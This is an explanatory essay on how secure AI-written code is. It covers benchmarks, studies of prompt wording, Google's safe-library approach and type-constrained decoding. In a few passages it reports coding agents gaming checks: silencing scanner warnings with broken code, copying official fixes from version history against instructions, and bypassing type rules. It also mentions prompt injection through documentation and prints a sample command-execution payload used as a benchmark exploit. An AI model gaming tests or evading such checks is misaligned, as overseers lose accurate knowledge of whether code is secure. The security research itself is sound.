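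In one scenario, the server is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. The prompt names the framework and contains a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing the requests a server accepts and the replies it sends. In Python, the shortest solution passes the expression to `eval`, which runs any text it receives as code.

BaxBench starts the finished server in a container, an isolated environment that the testers can throw away afterwards. A functional test sends an ordinary expression over the network, say `2*(3+4)`, and expects 14. The `eval` version passes. An exploit then sends text that is valid Python but isn't arithmetic:

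```python
__import__('os').system('touch /tmp/attacked')
```

If the server evaluates the attacker's input, the operating system creates a file called `attacked`. Finding that file in the container proves that a stranger can run commands on the server. A task counts as correct and secure only if the server passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds. A careful programmer would accept only numbers, brackets and operators, but might write that check incorrectly. In one 2026 run, the model's check rejected every valid expression, so the server failed its functional tests.

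When BaxBench appeared in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a correct server in 62% of tasks, and on average the exploits broke about half of each model's correct servers. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that by 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.1% on the published leaderboard for servers that were both correct and secure. In Farinha's own runs, an agent using the later Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 16 of 28 scenarios with one Python framework and 18 of 28 with another. With so few scenarios, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, which is too wide to tell whether the newer model is better.

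BaxBench can also add a reminder that lists every weakness the exploits will test. Its developers call this unrealistic and use it to estimate how much prompting alone could achieve. It raised Opus 4.5's score from 56.1% to 68.6%. Farinha takes this to mean that some failures come from the task description, because the model could write the secure version but was not asked for it. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports his view with a more realistic method. A second model reads only the task and names the weaknesses likely to arise, and the programming model then receives a short official description of each. On CWEval, this raised the average share of working, secure code from 49.7% to 69.6%. On another benchmark, the share of code judged safe reached 91% with relevant weaknesses and 44% with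 randomly chosen ones.

### Rewording the prompt

Since a helpful hint can raise a score by 20 points, other changes to the prompt might lower it. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested this on SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, three methods whose developers had reported large security gains. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the comments around each task without changing the task. One rewrite reversed the advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". Another phrased the comments as a beginner's question. Other changes removed nearly all the comments or, for PromSec, which repairs existing code, added lines that never run.

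The damage was moderate by the methods' own measures, which rely on scanners. With SVEN, the share of a small model's programs rated secure fell from 93.7% by 13 points under the reversed advice and by nine points under the beginner's question. SafeCoder's share fell from 89.0% to 80.6% and 86.3%, respectively. PromSec's share rose under every change, from 88% to as much as 98%. The researchers suspected that PromSec had become good at passing Bandit's checks, since Bandit was the only scanner used to evaluate it.

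They then moved all three methods to a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check function and security together:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passes, with reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Passes, with a beginner's question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

PromSec's code got a near-perfect scan result, but 60% of it did not run. In one case, PromSec wrote a correct key generator as a script instead of the function the task asked for, so the tests could not call it.

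The paper's headline figures for the same experiment are higher, with 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5% of programs supposedly passing both the unit tests and three other checkers. These figures cannot be right, because every program that passes all four checks also passes the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the headline figures almost equal the share of programs that GPT-4o, one of the checkers, approved by itself. The unit-test rows in the table above do not have this problem.

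The results are weak evidence about current models. The researchers attacked methods built on CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, and an unmodified CodeGen of the size used for SVEN's scores solves only 14% of a standard set of simple programming problems at the first attempt. Reversed advice is also an odd test, since a model that leaves out validation after reading "disable input validation" is arguably following instructions. The beginner's question is fairer because real users write like that, and it more than halved the share of SVEN's and PromSec's programs that passed. A benchmark that uses one wording for each task cannot detect this sensitivity to wording.

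### Agents in whole projects

Programmers increasingly use agents, which can read a project's files, run its tests and correct their own mistakes. The best 2026 benchmark of the security of the code they write is LSCBench, from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 of them public and 35 that security experts rebuilt from their own companies' code. Each becomes three tasks, in which the agent rewrites the vulnerable function, the whole file, or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks in seven languages. The agent must write an average of 155 lines in the function tasks and 4,120 in the project tasks. The instructions describe only what the code must do. The benchmark then runs hidden functional tests, followed by a recorded attack on the original vulnerability.

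The researchers found that many tests in the collection they drew on inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. Experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. As a control, the team pasted the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required that this code still fail the security tests. They also deleted the project's version history because an agent could have copied the fix from it.

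The six agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. The share completed with code that was both working and secure ranged from 16.4% to 25.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest. Fable 5 secured all three versions of a vulnerability in only about 12% of cases. Of the 450 tasks, 252 were not secured by any agent.

In one task, the agent had to rebuild a Java service that imports an archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the default YAML reader, which creates any type of object named in the uploaded file, so an attacker can make the server do things it should not. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe reader. A user who only tried the import feature would not notice the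 difference.

The agents did best on memory errors, where 34% of attempts were working and secure. A careful C programmer checks array bounds out of habit, without knowing who will use the program. The agents did worst where the defence depends on a policy they had not been given. Only 2.4% of attempts succeeded on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to fetch an address it should refuse, and 0.7% on information exposure, where a response includes data it should withhold.

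Wu and colleagues also reran four agents with one extra sentence that asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Agent's model | Works and is secure | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four improved greatly, with almost no loss of function, but request forgery and information exposure stayed near the bottom.

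These percentages don't measure the share of everyday AI-written code that is secure, because the researchers deliberately chose public vulnerabilities with large fixes in big projects, then favoured severe kinds of flaw. Some agents, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also sometimes reproduced the original project's published code from memory, including its vulnerability, which would be less likely in a new project. Several of the researchers belong to the team that makes Qwen, and a Qwen model helped write the tests and instructions, although that model finished in the middle of the field.

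Results on a second benchmark showed the same pattern. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes, an academic set of 200 project-level tasks. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent produced working code for 62.6% of the tasks and secure working code for 17.3%.

### What an attack can prove

A successful attack, such as one that creates a file on the server or retrieves another user's records, proves that the program is flawed without relying on a scanner's rule or a reviewer's judgement. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes this kind of test as an upper bound on security, because a program that passes may still have a vulnerability.

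These scores depend on the quality of the tests. Endor Labs found that some security tests require implementation details an agent could hardly guess, so a safe program would fail them. It removed those tasks from the score but kept them to detect cheating, since an agent that passes one may have copied the official fix.

A program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. A calculator that rejects any text containing `import` would stop the attack above, but Python has other ways to reach the operating system. A program may also have a different kind of flaw, such as a missing check on who owns a record, which only a test that logs in as one user and requests another's records will find.

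Some attacks never reach their target. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 security requirements selected from a manual that he maintains, and its code became stricter. One server refused the password `pass1`, which BaxBench's tests use, because it required at least eight characters, and another would not start with the short secret that the benchmark supplies. The exploits could not run to completion on 10 of the 28 servers, compared with five without the requirements. Among the correct servers, 86% resisted every exploit, up from 65%, but the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18. The code may well have been safer than the one extra success suggests, but an exploit that cannot log in doesn't show whether the code is secure.

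The correction formula for scanners also shows how many flawed programs the attacks may miss. A well-made exploit raises no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate a is zero and the true share of flawed programs is v = f / r, where f is the share of programs that the exploits broke and r is the share of flawed programs they can break. Without Farinha's requirements, Opus 4.5 wrote 26 correct servers and the exploits broke nine of them, so at least 35% were flawed. The true share is 43% if the exploits can break 80% of flawed servers, and 69% if they can break half.

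### The case for benchmarks, and its limits

Benchmarks can test properties that no one has written down in a form a proof tool could use, such as which data a web page may reveal or which addresses a server should refuse to fetch. A general rule would require a precise account of the whole application's purpose, but a tester needs only one request that clearly ought to fail. Benchmarks can also give every model the same tasks, which helps buyers choose between models and lets developers see whether a new release has become worse. When attackers invent a technique, testers can add it to the benchmark and run it against existing code without redesigning a language or redoing any proofs.

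The LSCBench results support the first of these advantages. The lowest scores are for unstated policies, and a compiler would accept code that violates them. But the benchmark tests a policy only where its designers have already discovered a violation. Each of its eight scenarios for information exposure is built around a previously found leak. These scenarios show that agents rarely consider what to withhold, but a developer cannot tell from them whether a new application leaks something else, and someone still has to decide who may see what in that application.

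As with Veracode's scores, large gaps are more reliable than rankings. All six agents in LSCBench scored over 50 points higher on working code than on secure code, a gap too large for any plausible error in the tests to remove. But Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only about two tasks out of 450, each agent tried every task once, and the two models ran in different agent programs. One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 21.5 points, while less than nine points separated the best model from the worst. A company that uses the top model without mentioning security could easily get less secure code than one that asks a middling model for secure code.

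Benchmarks keep up with attackers only if their maintainers update them, and maintainers also have to guard against agents that cheat. Endor Labs caught agents searching a project's version history for the official fix, despite instructions not to, and had to add a system that detects this. *SecProbe* (2026) checks the tests themselves. An AI agent builds a secure version of each project and then weakens it in several ways. The secure version must score 100 and every weakened version must score clearly lower, so a test suite that misses one of the planted flaws fails the check. Designers can use this to estimate r only for the flaws they thought of planting.

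A better test suite also makes earlier scores obsolete. The same model may score 60% against last year's exploits and 50% against this year's. Santos de Moura and colleagues have released the programs from their CWEval study, so anyone can test them against a new attack and recalculate the results. Owners of deployed software would have to retest each program they run whenever someone finds a new way to attack it.

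## Safe languages and libraries in deployed software

To avoid this kind of retesting for injection and memory flaws, Google's security engineers have spent more than a decade changing the languages and libraries that the company's programmers use, so that the dangerous form of a common operation either does not compile or works only inside a few reviewed modules. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains why the method should work, and Google has published several years of figures on these flaws.

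### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Kern calls an operation risky if it is safe only when some condition holds at the moment the program performs it, and the programmer has to make sure that it does. He calls this condition a safety precondition. Reading item `i` of an array in C is safe only if the array has an item `i`. Following a pointer (a stored memory address) is safe only if that memory still belongs to the object the program expects to find there. Running a SQL query is safe only if none of its text came from an untrusted source.

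These preconditions usually aren't written in the code. In `find_records`, the call `db.execute(query)` accepts any text. Because `find_records` pastes `criterion` into the query, it has its own precondition that `criterion` is harmless, and any function that passes its own input to `find_records` inherits that precondition. To check whether one query is safe, a reviewer has to trace its text back through every caller, perhaps into files that other teams maintain.

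Memory errors arise in the same way. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) describes a developer who finds that a large C++ program never releases certain objects and adds a line to free them. The change looks correct, but code in a file the developer never opened still uses those objects later. In a program of that size, even developers who fully understand this kind of bug will sometimes introduce it.

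### Safe abstractions

Kern's remedy is to put every risky operation inside a safe abstraction, a module whose public functions have no safety preconditions. The module's own code ensures that the preconditions of the risky operations inside it always hold.

The simplest way to enforce a safety condition is to check it while the program runs. Rust, a language that competes with C and C++ for fast, low-level software, has a list type named `Vec` that stores its length along with its contents. When a program asks for item `i`, `Vec` compares `i` with the length and stops with an error if `i` is too large. The caller should still supply a valid index, but an invalid one causes an error instead of letting an attacker read or overwrite memory. An attacker who can trigger the error may still be able to take a server down.

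Some preconditions are too hard to check this way. `Vec` also depends on its stored address pointing to a block of memory big enough for all its items, and there is no quick test for that. Instead, the address and length are private, so only functions inside the module can touch them. The function that creates a `Vec` allocates enough memory, and every other function in the module leaves the two fields consistent. This is a type invariant, a property that holds for every value of a type for as long as the value exists. To confirm it, a reviewer needs to read only that module, not the millions of lines that use `Vec`.

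Kern derives the method from formal verification, where people prove programs correct with logic. They write {P} S {Q} to mean that if P holds before the program executes S, then Q holds afterwards. P and Q together form a contract. For the database call, it would be:

{safe(q)} execute(q) {no injected command has run}

Taken literally, the contract requires every function that calls `execute` to prove safe(q), or to pass the obligation on to its own callers, until it covers the whole program. Kern instead defines a type T such that

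for every value t of type T, safe(t) holds,

and changes `execute` so that it accepts only values of type T. Someone still has to show that every T is safe, but only once, inside the module that defines T, because no other code can create one. Everywhere else, the remaining obligation is to pass a value of the right type, which an ordinary compiler checks at every call. If all the risky operations in a program sit inside safe abstractions, and the rest of the program contains none, then the whole program is free of the flaws in question.

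### Repairing the database query

For SQL, the condition that someone "safely constructed" the query is too vague to check, and a piece of text carries no record of where its characters came from. Kern therefore uses a stricter condition that a compiler can enforce: the query must consist entirely of text that a programmer wrote in the program's source code. Google's type for such queries is TrustedSqlString. Kern presents it in Go, a language that checks types before a program runs, and a cut-down version needs only a few lines:

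```go
package safesql

import "database/sql"

type literal string

type TrustedSqlString struct{ text string }

func New(s literal) TrustedSqlString {
	return TrustedSqlString{string(s)}
}

func (q TrustedSqlString) Append(s literal) TrustedSqlString {
	return TrustedSqlString{q.text + string(s)}
}

type SafeDB struct{ db *sql.DB }

func (s SafeDB) Query(q TrustedSqlString, args ...any) (*sql.Rows, error) {
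	return s.db.Query(q.text, args...)
}
```

In Go, names that begin with a lowercase letter are private to their package, so other code cannot refer to the type `literal` or the field `text`. A caller can still pass quoted text directly to a function that expects a `literal`, but cannot pass a variable of type `string`, because converting it would require naming the private type. `New` and `Append` therefore accept only text that was fixed when the program compiled. Each TrustedSqlString starts as such text and grows only by adding more of it, so the whole query comes from the source code.

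Here is `find_records` translated into Go with its original mistake:

```go
func findRecords(db safesql.SafeDB, user, criterion string) (*sql.Rows, error) {
	query := "SELECT * FROM records WHERE owner = '" + user +
		"' AND title = '" + criterion + "'"
	return db.Query(query)
}
```

The compiler rejects it:

```
cannot use query (variable of type string) as safesql.TrustedSqlString value in argument to db.Query
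```

Wrapping the text as `safesql.New(query)` produces a similar error, because `query` is still a variable of type `string`. The obvious version that does compile is the safe one:

```go
func findRecords(db safesql.SafeDB, user, criterion string) (*sql.Rows, error) {
	query := safesql.New("SELECT * FROM records WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?")
	return db.Query(query, user, criterion)
}
```

This query is parameterised, with question marks where the two values belong. If Ana now types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for one of her records with exactly that title and finds nothing. New attack strings will fail for the same reason, because user text never becomes part of the command. Every query in a program gets this check each time the program compiles, so nobody has to estimate how often its author makes a mistake.

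The rule also rejects some harmless programs, as a sound checker must. A programmer who cleaned `criterion` before pasting it in would get the same error as one who didn't. Programmers can usually work around this. If users can choose how to sort their records, for example, the program can pick from fragments written in its source, calling `query.Append(" ORDER BY created")` when Ana chooses to sort by date. Google's version also accepts text from trusted configuration files.

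Python, the language of the original example, gives weaker protection. Its 2022 release added a LiteralString type for the same purpose, but Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so the rule takes effect only if someone runs a separate type checker. Python's private fields are also private only by convention.

Google handles web pages in a similar way. Its page templates escape every plain string, replacing characters that a browser might read as code, and insert text unchanged only if it has the type SafeHtml. The author of a page no longer needs to know which variables carry text from outside. Veracode attributed models' poor scores on cross-site scripting to the difficulty of knowing this. The templates also don't escape safe text twice, because it has its own type.

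### Escape hatches and allowlists

The `safesql` package does not stop a programmer from importing Go's original database package and pasting text into a query there. Such workarounds are hard to remove altogether because the safe module itself has to call the risky function, but a company can control who uses them.

Rust builds this control into the language. Its compiler rejects risky operations unless the programmer puts them in a block marked `unsafe`, and one line at the top of a library forbids such blocks throughout it. In other languages, a company can add a check to its build process that fails whenever a file calls a risky function, unless the file is on a central allowlist. Security experts maintain the list and read all of a module before adding it, because the precondition may depend on code far from the risky call. Kern recommends that the error message name the safe alternative,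 so developers learn about it when they need it. He says a text search before each change goes in is enough for a small project.

The arrangement works only if developers rarely need an exception, so the experts have to build safe libraries for nearly everything beforehand. According to Kern, one small team at Google maintains both the libraries and the checks for thousands of application developers.

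Some languages give modules less protection than the argument assumes. Java's reflection feature lets a program change another module's private fields, and TypeScript's type checker is unsound. The experts can also make mistakes, since most check safe abstractions by careful reading rather than formal proof. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanning system to find memory bugs in modules that nearly every Rust program depends on. In some cases, a program with no `unsafe` blocks of its own could trigger them. One cause was library code that relied on user-supplied functions being correct, which a safe abstraction is not supposed to do.

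### Google's record

Google used to see tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in a large web application such as Gmail, according to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*. Kern reports that the hundreds of applications built on the hardened frameworks now average less than one report a year combined. His 2024 article puts the figure in the low single digits and attributes part of what remains to old components that are still exempt from the rules. Google Photos, which was built on these frameworks from the start, has never had a cross-site scripting report. The hundreds of applications that use the typed database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaws in more than ten years.

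Android is the best-documented case. Around 2019, its developers began writing new components mainly in memory-safe languages (Java, Kotlin and Rust) and left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that this share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

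A share can fall because other kinds of flaw became more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory flaws for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September. If the counts and the percentages cover the same flaws, they imply roughly the following:

| Android vulnerabilities | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 |
| Share of the total | 76% | 24% |
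| Implied total | 293 | 150 |
| Implied number of other flaws | 70 | 114 |

Memory errors fell by about 84%. Their share of all flaws fell partly because other flaws rose by about 60%. If other flaws had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34% of the 2024 total instead of 24%.

The count fell this far even though most of Android was still C and C++. Google attributes this to the age of the code. People find and fix flaws over time, and most flaws are in new or recently changed code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the density of flaws in unchanged code shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/λ) after t years. With λ = 2.5 years, which fits Android and the Chromium browser, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes in a study of open-source projects, the factor is 3.4. A project that stops adding unsafe code therefore gets safer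 without rewriting its existing code. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch languages. By the end it contained more unsafe code than at the start, but far fewer memory flaws.

Vander Stoep also compares Rust with C and C++. Android contains about five million lines of Rust, and its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, in code for decoding images. They fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway. The Rust code therefore had about 0.2 potential memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical rate close to 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

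A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but the gap between Rust and C and C++ remains large after allowing for this. If the expected number of flaws is m, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% at m = 4.7. That gives an upper limit of 0.95 flaws per million lines, about a thousand times lower than in C and C++. Because the Rust code is young, some of its flaws will not have been found yet. If a typical line is one year old and flaws take 2.5 years on average to be found, only a third of them would have been found by now. With both adjustments, the density in Rust would still be about 350 times lower.

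About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler's guarantee is weakest. If those 200,000 lines had flaws at the same rate as C, the expected number would be about 200, but developers had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is partly because `unsafe` code gets extra scrutiny and partly because an `unsafe` block switches off only some of Rust's checks.

The 2026 figures do not extend the series because *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) count every kind of flaw together. The eightfold jump between those months must come mostly from how many flaws people found and when Google released the fixes, since Android's code cannot have worsened that much in a month. The yearly counts above could contain some of the same noise. For instance, memory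 flaws rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

These figures come from observation, not from an experiment that assigned some Google teams to the safe libraries and others to the old ones. Google was also improving its C and C++ during the same years, which it suggests may be why Android did better than the simulation. The C and C++ density is historical and includes code from before today's testing tools, and the components written in Rust were not chosen at random. Nearly all the numbers come from Google employees who designed or promoted the method.

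Vulnerability counts also measure reported flaws rather than actual ones. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, describes 95 reports that he sent to Google's reward programme for Android and its own devices. He says that Google closed eight as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities, yet the shipped code now contains a fix at the spot he had named. This is one researcher's side of a dispute over payment, but it shows how an official count can miss something. The word "vulnerability" can also cover different things in different languages. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing the numbers of published vulnerabilities, because people treat potential memory flaws differently in Rust and in C or C++. If a caller can corrupt memory by using a safe Rust function in an odd way, the function is at fault by definition, whereas in C most people would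 blame the caller. This inflates Rust's count, which makes its low vulnerability density more impressive.

Livshits (2026) objects more generally, in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, that a search that finds no flaw is weak evidence that none exists, and that newer models may break code that withstood older ones. This objection has less force against the SQL record, because the types give an independent reason to expect no flaws. Injection through these interfaces is impossible if the module is correct and nobody bypasses it. Ten years without a reported flaw is a fairly demanding test of those two conditions, given how many people look for flaws in Google's products.

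The alternative explanations also fit the evidence poorly. If researchers had lost interest in Android, reports of other flaws should have fallen too, but they seem to have risen. Better testing tools and more careful developers should have helped the rest of the industry as well, yet cross-site scripting and SQL injection were second and third on MITRE's 2023 list of the most stubborn weaknesses. The drop in memory-safety flaws as a share of Android's vulnerabilities followed the change in the language of new code, as the theory predicts. Hardening the old C and C++ probably accounts for some of the improvement, but a gap of several hundredfold between the languages is hard to attribute to anything else.

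It is less clear whether other companies could repeat this. Google centrally controls the code its developers write and can pay experts to build frameworks. A small firm cannot do that, but it can adopt existing tools such as Rust, Go, or a web framework that escapes text by default. The ongoing work looks modest. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He tried to make the comparison fair by using changes of similar size from overlapping groups of Google engineers.

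### Flaws that still compile

The query type does not catch a missing owner check, because `safesql.New("SELECT * FROM records WHERE title = ?")` still compiles. Kobzol gives a similar example for Rust, noting that a programmer in any language can forget to check that only administrators can open the administrators' page.

Better library design can cover part of this. A company could withhold `SafeDB` from application code and instead offer an object that belongs to the logged-in user and adds the owner condition to every query. That works while the rule is as simple as "users see their own records." Once there are shared folders, managers and support staff, someone has to work out and write down the rules, and code with a mistake in them still compiles. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* treats authorisation as a matter of design. Many applications share a general structure, such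 as a web page in front of a database, and a framework for that structure can at least handle the steps they all need.

Mistakes in business logic are even harder to prevent because they are specific to one application. A shop might accept the same discount code twice, or let a customer order minus three items and collect a refund. A type that allows only positive quantities would prevent the second mistake, but only if somebody had anticipated it. A safe library also cannot supply the unstated policies that coding agents missed most often in LSCBench.

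### Whether a model is a well-intentioned developer

Safe Coding is meant to help well-intentioned developers avoid accidental errors. Kern says it is not suitable where developers may be hostile, as in a cloud service that runs programs written by its customers. He gives the example of a function that rebuilds an untrusted string out of literals, one character at a time. With the module above, the function could have a separate branch for every character, so that if the next letter in Ana's search is an `a`, it appends the literal `"a"`. This code compiles and reintroduces SQL injection. Kern says this is not a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

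The Rust Project's *Security policy* likewise states that its tools assume a user's source code is trustworthy, reviewed and free of malicious code. *What constitutes a vulnerability*, by without.boats, explains that the author of a program can already make it do anything, so they gain nothing by tricking the compiler. Flaws in the language matter because an honest programmer might introduce a vulnerability by accident.

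Language models were not yet writing code when Google began this work, and it is not obvious which side of the line they fall on.

There is a good case for grouping models with honest developers, since their typical flaws look like oversights. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of programming by loose instructions to a model, points out that generated code can be insecure without an attacker. Training rewards code that runs and does what the request literally asks, and requests seldom mention security. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design*, add that models learn from public code of uneven quality. According to *Can AI find and repair insecure code*, which compares experiments from 2024 and 2025, model-written code is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code that developers write. Several LSCBench agents improved after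 a one-sentence reminder about security, which is also consistent with their flaws being oversights. A type checker raises the issue at every call, whether or not anybody remembers to ask. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues from his experience as a designer of Rust that its type system keeps agents on track. He quotes an engineer's figure that Meta's staff had written twice as much Rust by that point in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined.

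An agent can bypass these safeguards without malice. Its task is usually to make the build succeed and the tests pass, and both an `unsafe` block and the character-by-character function achieve that. Models have already taken such shortcuts, silencing Semgrep's warnings with broken programs and looking up official fixes in Endor Labs' tests. Matsakis also describes agents' bugs so strange that he could not imagine how they had come about. This weakens Kern's reassurance, which rests on what sensible people would never write. A popular model also repeats an odd habit for every customer, while a person's odd habit affects one team.

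An attacker can also influence a model by planting instructions in the documentation, web pages or code it reads. The honest-author assumption then fails, and obscure weaknesses begin to matter. Owen's *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (2026) describes a hole in Rust's compiler that only deliberately malicious code is likely to exploit. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan to close every known hole in the type system, says that such bugs have rarely if ever affected real systems. That is much less reassuring when the code's author is following an attacker's instructions than when the author is an honest human.

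For ordinary mistakes, such as pasting `criterion` into a query, the two answers have the same result, since the compiler rejects the code no matter who wrote it or why. They differ on what the author does next. A company can make that matter less by keeping the allowlist and the build check where the agent cannot edit them, and by sending each request for an exception to someone who did not ask for the code. That person should not be the programmer supervising the agent because, as Livshits notes, people who program this way tend to accept all the changes a model proposes. Similarly, InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's use of AI to translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust still needed continuing human oversight.

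Those controls block the easy workarounds for an agent optimizing only for a successful build. The agent can still write the character-by-character function, which needs no exception and triggers no check. Kern can say from long experience that his colleagues don't write such functions, but someone has to measure what models do when the compiler rejects their code.

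## Type checking applied to model output

Type checking usually happens after a model has written its code. If the compiler rejects the program, the model uses the error message to revise it, sometimes by fixing the mistake and sometimes by turning off the check. Researchers have also applied type checking as the model generates each token, so that it cannot finish a program the compiler would reject.

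### Blocking type errors during writing

A language model generates text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a control program draws one token and appends it to the text. In constrained decoding, before appending the drawn token, the control program checks whether the resulting text could still be completed into an allowed program. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

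An ordinary compiler can't do this check, because it judges finished programs and reports an error for almost any half-written one. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a checker that judges the beginnings of programs, for a core part of TypeScript. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the text so far, s, must belong to

Lᵖ = { s : for some continuation s′, the text s + s′ is in L }.

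Their example is a function that tests whether a piece of text contains a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number` turns the text into a number, which the function stores as `num`, but `parseInt` expects a string. CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the experiment, continued with `, 10)`, and the finished program did not compile.

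With the type constraint, the checker follows the text character by character using a prefix automaton. Each state of the automaton records which piece of syntax the text has reached, which variables exist, what types they have, and what type the surrounding code requires. After `parseInt(num`, the state records a number in a place that needs a string. From every state, some continuation leads to a complete, well-typed program. The checker blocks any token that would produce text matching no state.

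To keep dead ends out, the checker has to work out whether anything written after `num` could still turn the number into a string. It searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations. Adding another number leads from number back to number. Reading the member `toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to string, the required type. The checker therefore allows `.toString()` and blocks anything that would end the argument while it is still a number. Here are its verdicts on five continuations, beside those of a checker that knows only the grammar:

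| Next text | Grammar only | With types | Reason for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocks | blocks | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | allows | blocks | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | allows | blocks | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allows | blocks | `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | allows | allows | |

Some operations lead to ever more complicated types, so the search needs a limit. Because it skips the most complicated types, it sometimes blocks a correct program, but it never allows an ill-typed one.

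The researchers tested six openly published models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Without constraints, 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so a grammar check could remove few of them:

| Writing functions from a description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 3,816 | 2,304 |
| Compile errors, no constraint | 292 | 248 |
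| Compile errors, ideal grammar check | 259 | 233 |
| Compile errors, type constraint | 94 | 117 |
| Average reduction per model, grammar | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| Average reduction per model, types | 75.3% | 52.1% |

Each model counts equally in the averages. On HumanEval, CodeLlama and the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, made most of the errors and improved less than the others, so total errors fell by only 68%.

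The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that compiled without the constraint and applied it only when a model rewrote a program that had failed to compile. Many of the remaining errors were in programs the model never finished. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from sorting a single number, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept chaining calls until it reached its output limit. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative average of only 3.5%, while the median generation time rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

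This method has few errors left to fix on such tasks with current models, since nearly every answer in Veracode's latest rounds compiled. It may still help with rarer languages and stricter compilers. Mündler and colleagues cite compile error rates of 18% to 39% on difficult Rust tasks for three leading models of the time. The control program needs the model's full list of probabilities, which commercial services do not provide, so the company that runs the model would have to build in the checker.

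### Types that express security

Type checking can reject insecure code only if the types distinguish it from secure code. In a TypeScript version of `find_records`, the query with the user's text pasted into it would be a `string`, and an ordinary database library accepts any `string`, so a type-constrained decoder would allow every token of the version vulnerable to injection.

The result changes if the library accepts only a type like Google's TrustedSqlString. After the model writes `db.query(`, the required type is TrustedSqlString, and the search finds no operation that leads from `string` to that type. The decoder would block the pasted query before the model finished the line. Mündler and colleagues did not test such a library, but the search would handle this type like any other.

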